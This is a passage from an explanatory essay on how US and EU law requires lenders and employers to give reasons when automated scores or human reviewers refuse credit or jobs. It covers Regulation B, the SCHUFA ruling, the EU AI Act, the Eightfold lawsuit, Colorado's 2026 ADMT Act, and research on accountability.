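The commentary accepts more than one way of choosing the reasons, so a lender can give different explanations for the same refusal. If the lender compares the rejected applicant with applicants who just passed, she is 25 points short on card limits, 15 on time in her job and 5 on past repayment, so a letter with two reasons would list card use and length of employment. If it compares her with all applicants, she is 35 points short on past repayment and 30 on card limits, and the letter would list those two.

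She can't learn from either letter what would have changed the result. She needed 20 more points. She would have gained 25 and got the loan if her card use had matched that of applicants who narrowly passed, but only 15 if she had been in her job as long as they had been in theirs.

The codes can still help her find a mistake. If the letter lists card use, she has a reason to check whether her card issuer reported her credit limit correctly. But Regulation B does not require the lender to reopen her application if she finds an error, and nobody on its staff has to read the codes before the letter goes out.

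### When a person refuses someone who passed

Suppose another applicant passes the scorecard with 215, but an underwriter reads his bank statements and refuses him because his income varies too much from month to month. The commentary requires the lender to give reasons from the part of the process he failed, which was the underwriter's review. The letter has to mention his income, even if the scorecard also counted it. It would be wrong to list the factors on which he scored lowest, because he passed the scorecard.

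If a score falls in a grey band, where neither approval nor refusal is automatic, and a person reviews the application and refuses it, the lender must draw its reasons from both the score and the review. If a single fact such as a bankruptcy triggers an automatic refusal, the lender must name that fact.

These rules matter because most of the mortgage refusals that Bhutta and colleagues studied went against the software's recommendation, so the lender could not explain them by listing the factors the software counted against the applicant. Under the commentary, a lender may give "incomplete application" as a reason only when it lacks enough information to decide.

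Under Regulation B, when a person makes the decision, the reasons must relate to factors in the applicant's record "actually reviewed by the person making the decision". This is the closest the regulation comes to requiring ownership. A lender would struggle to write the rejection letter if its employee had a bad feeling about the borrower, as one German interviewee described. The employee might go back to the file to find what had bothered her and see that nothing in it justified a refusal. She might also cite a plausible factor from the file without mentioning the feeling, and the borrower could not tell which she had done.

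The duty can also arise before a customer fills in the form, so a loan officer cannot avoid giving reasons by discouraging him from doing so. If the officer looks at the customer's details and tells him that the lender would not approve a mortgage because of his bankruptcy, the commentary treats the conversation as a refusal that requires a notice.

### What remains of the federal guidance on complex models

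The CFPB used to give lenders specific advice about hard-to-explain software. Its *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) took the position that lenders using complex algorithms must still give specific reasons for a rejection and cannot use the model's opacity as an excuse. *Circular 2023-03* (2023) warned lenders against choosing the closest reason on the regulator's sample form when it does not reflect the real one.

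The CFPB withdrew both circulars on May 12, 2025 (CFPB, *Withdrawn Guidance*). The withdrawal is "not necessarily final", according to the notice quoted in America's Credit Unions' *Withdrawn! Sixty-Seven Pieces of Guidance Withdrawn by the CFPB*, but in the meantime the agency will not enforce or rely on the circulars. The National Consumer Law Center, whose lawyers represent borrowers, argues that they remain useful in private lawsuits (NCLC 2025).

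The duties that the withdrawn circulars interpreted are still in the regulation and its commentary. A lender must still disclose the factor it actually scored, such as "age of automobile" in the commentary's example, even if an applicant could not see how that factor relates to repaying a loan. Lenders no longer have a plain warning that the regulator would enforce this duty against those that use machine-learning models.

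The CFPB amended Regulation B in April 2026, effective July 21. National Law Review's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* (2026) lists the removal of disparate impact liability among the main changes, but lists no change to the notices of reasons. Disparate impact claims over home loans remain possible under the Fair Housing Act, according to Mondaq's *CFPB’s Final Rule Recalibrates Fair Lending Enforcement* (2026). A refused car-loan applicant will still receive reasons, but has less chance of using them to challenge a neutral rule that hurts one group more than another.

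### When the score counts as the decision in Europe

The protections in EU data protection law depend partly on how much of the decision a person made. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions that rely solely on automated processing and seriously affect someone. Where it permits such a decision, for example because a contract requires it, the person affected can usually demand human intervention and contest the result. Another article gives them a right to meaningful information about the logic involved.

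Lenders who buy scores could seem to escape these rules by having an employee sign off on each decision. The European Court of Justice addressed this problem in December 2023, in a case about the German credit bureau SCHUFA. A bank had refused a borrower a loan after receiving her score. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method in general terms, but withheld the details as a trade secret. It argued that it only supplied information and that the bank made the decision.

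The court ruled that a credit bureau makes an automated decision when it produces a score, if the lender "draws strongly" on that score when deciding whether to make a contract. Otherwise the borrower could be left without an explanation, because the bureau would deny having made a decision and the lender would not know how the score was calculated. Züger and colleagues take the judgment to mean that a process remains automated when a person merely accepts the system's recommendation. That is a sensible reading of the judgment's consequences, though strictly the court treated the bureau's scoring as the decision.

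The court gave no percentage for "strongly". The German court that referred the case had found that a low score almost always led to a refusal, which made the case easy to classify. A bank whose analysts regularly approve people with poor scores would be harder to classify. The judgment gives lenders a reason to let staff depart from the score, since real discretion may take the bank outside the rule. It could also encourage staff at other banks to treat a refusal as SCHUFA's decision.

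US law attributes the decision to the lender, not the credit bureau. PYMNTS's *Fed's AI Warning Puts Banks' Credit Denials Under Scrutiny* (2026) notes that a lender must identify the company whose consumer report contributed to a denial. Under the Fair Credit Reporting Act, the lender must also state that this company did not make the decision and cannot explain it. The same bureau score could therefore count as the decision in Germany but only as evidence in the United States.

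A mobile phone company in Austria refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. In February 2025, the European court held that she was entitled to an intelligible explanation of how Dun & Bradstreet had actually used her data to reach the result, and that a complex formula would not be enough. If Dun & Bradstreet claimed that the explanation would reveal a trade secret, it had to show the material to a court or regulator, which would weigh the company's interest in secrecy against the customer's interest in an explanation.

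The court suggested that it might be enough to tell the customer how far different data would have changed the result. The applicant with 180 points would be told that she would have scored 205 if her card use had matched the average among those who just passed. This is more useful than "proportion of card limits in use", which would satisfy Regulation B. However, the right applies to automated decisions, so it may not help a borrower whose file a person has properly reviewed.

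Article 86 of the EU's AI Act would fill part of this gap. It lets a person ask an organisation that used a high-risk AI system to explain the system's role in the organisation's decision and the main elements of that decision. High-risk systems include those that filter job applications or assess consumers' creditworthiness. The right covers decisions made "on the basis of" the system's output, so it can apply even when a recruiter made the final choice. The rejection must have a legal or similarly serious effect, and the applicant must believe that it harmed her health, safety or fundamental rights.

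The right to an explanation in Article 86 of the EU AI Act was due to apply from August 2, 2026. That July, an amending law postponed the main duties for high-risk hiring and credit systems until December 2, 2027. Article 86 is in a different chapter from those duties, so on a literal reading it already applies. But the rules for deciding which systems are high-risk are in the postponed chapter, and a company could argue that nobody can use the right until those rules take effect. An applicant who wants an explanation before December 2027 would be safer relying on the GDPR.

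### Job applicants and the Eightfold suit

A US employer can usually reject someone without giving a reason. The warehouse applicant ranked 140th would receive the same email as every other rejected applicant. If he sued for discrimination, the employer would probably have to give a legitimate reason, but it would do so months later and lawyers would help write it.

Background checks are one exception. Under the Fair Credit Reporting Act, an employer that intends to reject an applicant because of a report from an outside agency must first give him a copy and a summary of his rights, and he can then dispute errors. In January 2026, two applicants, Erin Kistler and Sruti Bhaumik, sued in California to apply this law to Eightfold, whose software scores applicants for large employers. They argue that Eightfold is a consumer reporting agency because it compiles information about applicants and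 rates how well they suit a job. Eightfold says it uses data supplied by candidates and its customers.

The theory has a precedent in a 2024 CFPB circular on "algorithmic scores" in employment, but the agency withdrew that circular with the others. The applicants complain that they could not see or correct what the software recorded, so unlike Mobley in his case against Workday, they do not have to show that it treated any group unfairly.

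Even if they win, the employer would not have to give reasons for a rejection. An applicant would see the report, and the employer would have to name the company that produced it. The applicant might discover that the software had missed five years of his experience, but he would not learn whether the recruiter had stopped reading at 50. The notice would again state that the scoring company had not made the decision.

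### Colorado's law

Colorado has gone further than other US states in giving employers the duties that lenders have. In May 2026 it replaced its unused 2024 AI law with the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act. According to National Law Review's *Colorado Adopts AI Rules Covering Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (2026), the law covers software that materially influences consequential decisions, and the state's Department of Law adopted the detailed rules on November 19.

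The law takes effect on January 1, 2027. The AI company xAI has challenged it in federal court. According to Moore & Van Allen's *Colorado ADMT Act Update* (2026), xAI has until December 17, 28 days from the adoption of the rules, to ask the court to block the law. A court order prevents the attorney general from enforcing the law until 14 days after a ruling on that request.

A company must send a further notice within 30 days of an adverse decision. The Colorado Department of Law (2026) proposed in August that the notice give the software's role and the principal reasons for the outcome. Lenders can use their federal notices if these also meet the state's requirements. Crosman (2026) writes in *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks* that banks will have to show customers the data that AI used to deny a loan and let them correct mistakes.

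The change would be greater for employers. Fisher Phillips' *Colorado Releases Proposed Rulebook for AI-Assisted Hiring and Employment Decisions* warns that, under the August draft, an employer would break the rule if it could not explain the principal reasons for a tool's output. The firm concludes that a tool would be unusable for hiring in Colorado if its vendor could not supply those reasons. A recruiter could no longer leave understanding the match score to the vendor. The department revised its draft in October, and under that version an employer keeps its own duties when a third party runs the tool for it, according to Mondaq's *Colorado’s Interim Draft ADMT Rules* (2026).

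The August draft would also have made it harder for an employer to say that its recruiters decide. The law firm Seyfarth describes a presumption in the draft that a score influenced the outcome if the score screened what the decision-maker saw and matched the result. The warehouse employer's ranking fits this description, because nobody read the 250 applications below the top 50 and all of them were unsuccessful. To rebut the presumption, the employer might have needed evidence that a person had used independent judgement, whereas in New York City an employer can avoid an audit by claiming that its staff have discretion.

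Colorado's law also lets people ask for a human to reconsider a decision. As introduced, the Colorado General Assembly's bill, *Concerning the Use of Automated Decision-Making Technology in Consequential Decisions* (2026), describes a trained reviewer who considers the primary evidence, can override the decision and "does not default to the system output". A CleverLoan consultant could not have filled this role. The right to human review comes closer to requiring ownership in conduct than a duty to write reasons does, because the reviewer must examine the evidence and be free to change the decision.

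But companies owe this review only where it is commercially reasonable, given its cost, the potential harm and the availability of qualified staff. A company that refuses must support its refusal with specific evidence. An employer with 2,000 applicants for one post will probably argue that it cannot review them all, although it would only have to review those who ask. Employers may therefore find it easiest to justify refusing a review to the applicants whose applications are most likely to go unread.

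### When having to justify a decision improves it

In *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability* (1999), the psychologists Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock reviewed decades of experiments and found that only certain kinds of accountability encourage careful, self-critical thought. People need to know before they form an opinion that they will have to justify it to an audience whose views they don't know. That audience should also be well informed, interested in accuracy, concerned with how they decided and entitled to ask for their reasons.

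It matters when people learn that they must give reasons for a decision, because they tend to defend a position once they have taken it. In one of Tetlock's experiments, participants read the evidence in a murder case and judged whether the defendant was guilty. Those who did not expect to justify their verdict gave too much weight to whatever they read first. Participants avoided this mistake if they knew before reading the evidence that they would have to justify their verdict, but not if they found out afterwards.

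People who have to explain a decision may give whatever reasons they know their audience wants to hear. Even the right kind of accountability can do harm, because someone trying to be thorough may give weight to irrelevant details. A recruiter who has to explain a rejection might read the whole résumé and then hold the applicant's hobbies against him.

Regulation B meets some of these conditions. An underwriter knows before she opens a file that she will have to give reasons for a refusal, and the borrower is entitled to them. But the borrower cares mainly about the result, knows little about underwriting and may never speak to her. Because the letter comes from the lender, the borrower may never learn who she is either. The underwriter's employer and its examiners know more about underwriting, but if she knows which reasons they accept without question, she can choose one of those.

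The duty to write a letter also applies only to refusals. This might make an underwriter consider a refusal more carefully, which could help borrowers, but it could also lead her to approve a doubtful loan to avoid the work. The incentive is reversed after a "caution" from Freddie Mac's program, because she then has to justify an approval.

An employer could come closer to what Lerner and Tetlock recommend by having a manager ask the recruiter how she assessed a few applicants, picked at random after she had read the files. The manager would not reveal his own opinion, and the recruiter would have to know about these conversations in advance. However, most of the evidence comes from laboratory participants with no backlog, and expecting such questions made no clear difference to how much the Graz students checked.

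### When software writes the reasons

The conditions in the review depend on someone making a judgement and then having to defend it. If a scorecard produces both the refusal of the applicant with 180 points and the reason codes, the loan officer has no judgement to defend. She can relay the codes accurately without knowing why card use lowered the score by 25 points. The German loan advisers who could not explain refusals were in much the same position.

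The people who design a lender's scorecard have decisions to defend, including the choice of factors, the pass mark and the method for selecting reasons. A duty to explain might make them more careful. They might, for example, drop a factor they would be embarrassed to print. That would be a benefit, but the designers, not the loan officer, would own these decisions.

The problem is different when a person refuses and software drafts the explanation. An underwriter who has turned down the applicant with 215 points could ask a language model to suggest reasons from his file. It might produce a fluent paragraph about his short time in his job when her concern was his variable income. The letter would look more thoughtful than a reason code, but it would be inaccurate, and she would have skipped putting her own reasons into words. She could avoid this by writing her reasons first and using the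 software only to make them clearer. Surati and colleagues' proposal that recruiters record their views before seeing AI material would have a similar effect.

Relaying reasons could also increase ownership in some cases. A loan officer who has to read out "share of card limits in use" to a borrower may learn that the borrower has just paid off the card, and decide to refer the application to someone more senior. An automatic letter would not give her this opportunity. She can refer the application only if the lender allows someone to reconsider the decision, and is more likely to do so if she has time for the conversation.

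No study seems to have directly tested whether a duty to give reasons makes lenders or recruiters feel more responsible for rejections, or check them more carefully. The research on accountability mostly concerns other tasks, and the studies in which lending or hiring staff explain their decisions were not designed to isolate the effect of this duty. For example, Chen and colleagues had loan officers' written reasons, but every officer had to write them and the records covered only approved loans.

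If Colorado's law survives the challenge, an employer with recruiters there and in a neighbouring state may be able to test this by recording how many applications each group opens before and after it starts sending notices. A lender could learn more by randomly assigning some underwriters to write their own reasons and others to approve a software draft, then comparing how long they spend on each file, how often they change their minds and how responsible they feel for the refusal.
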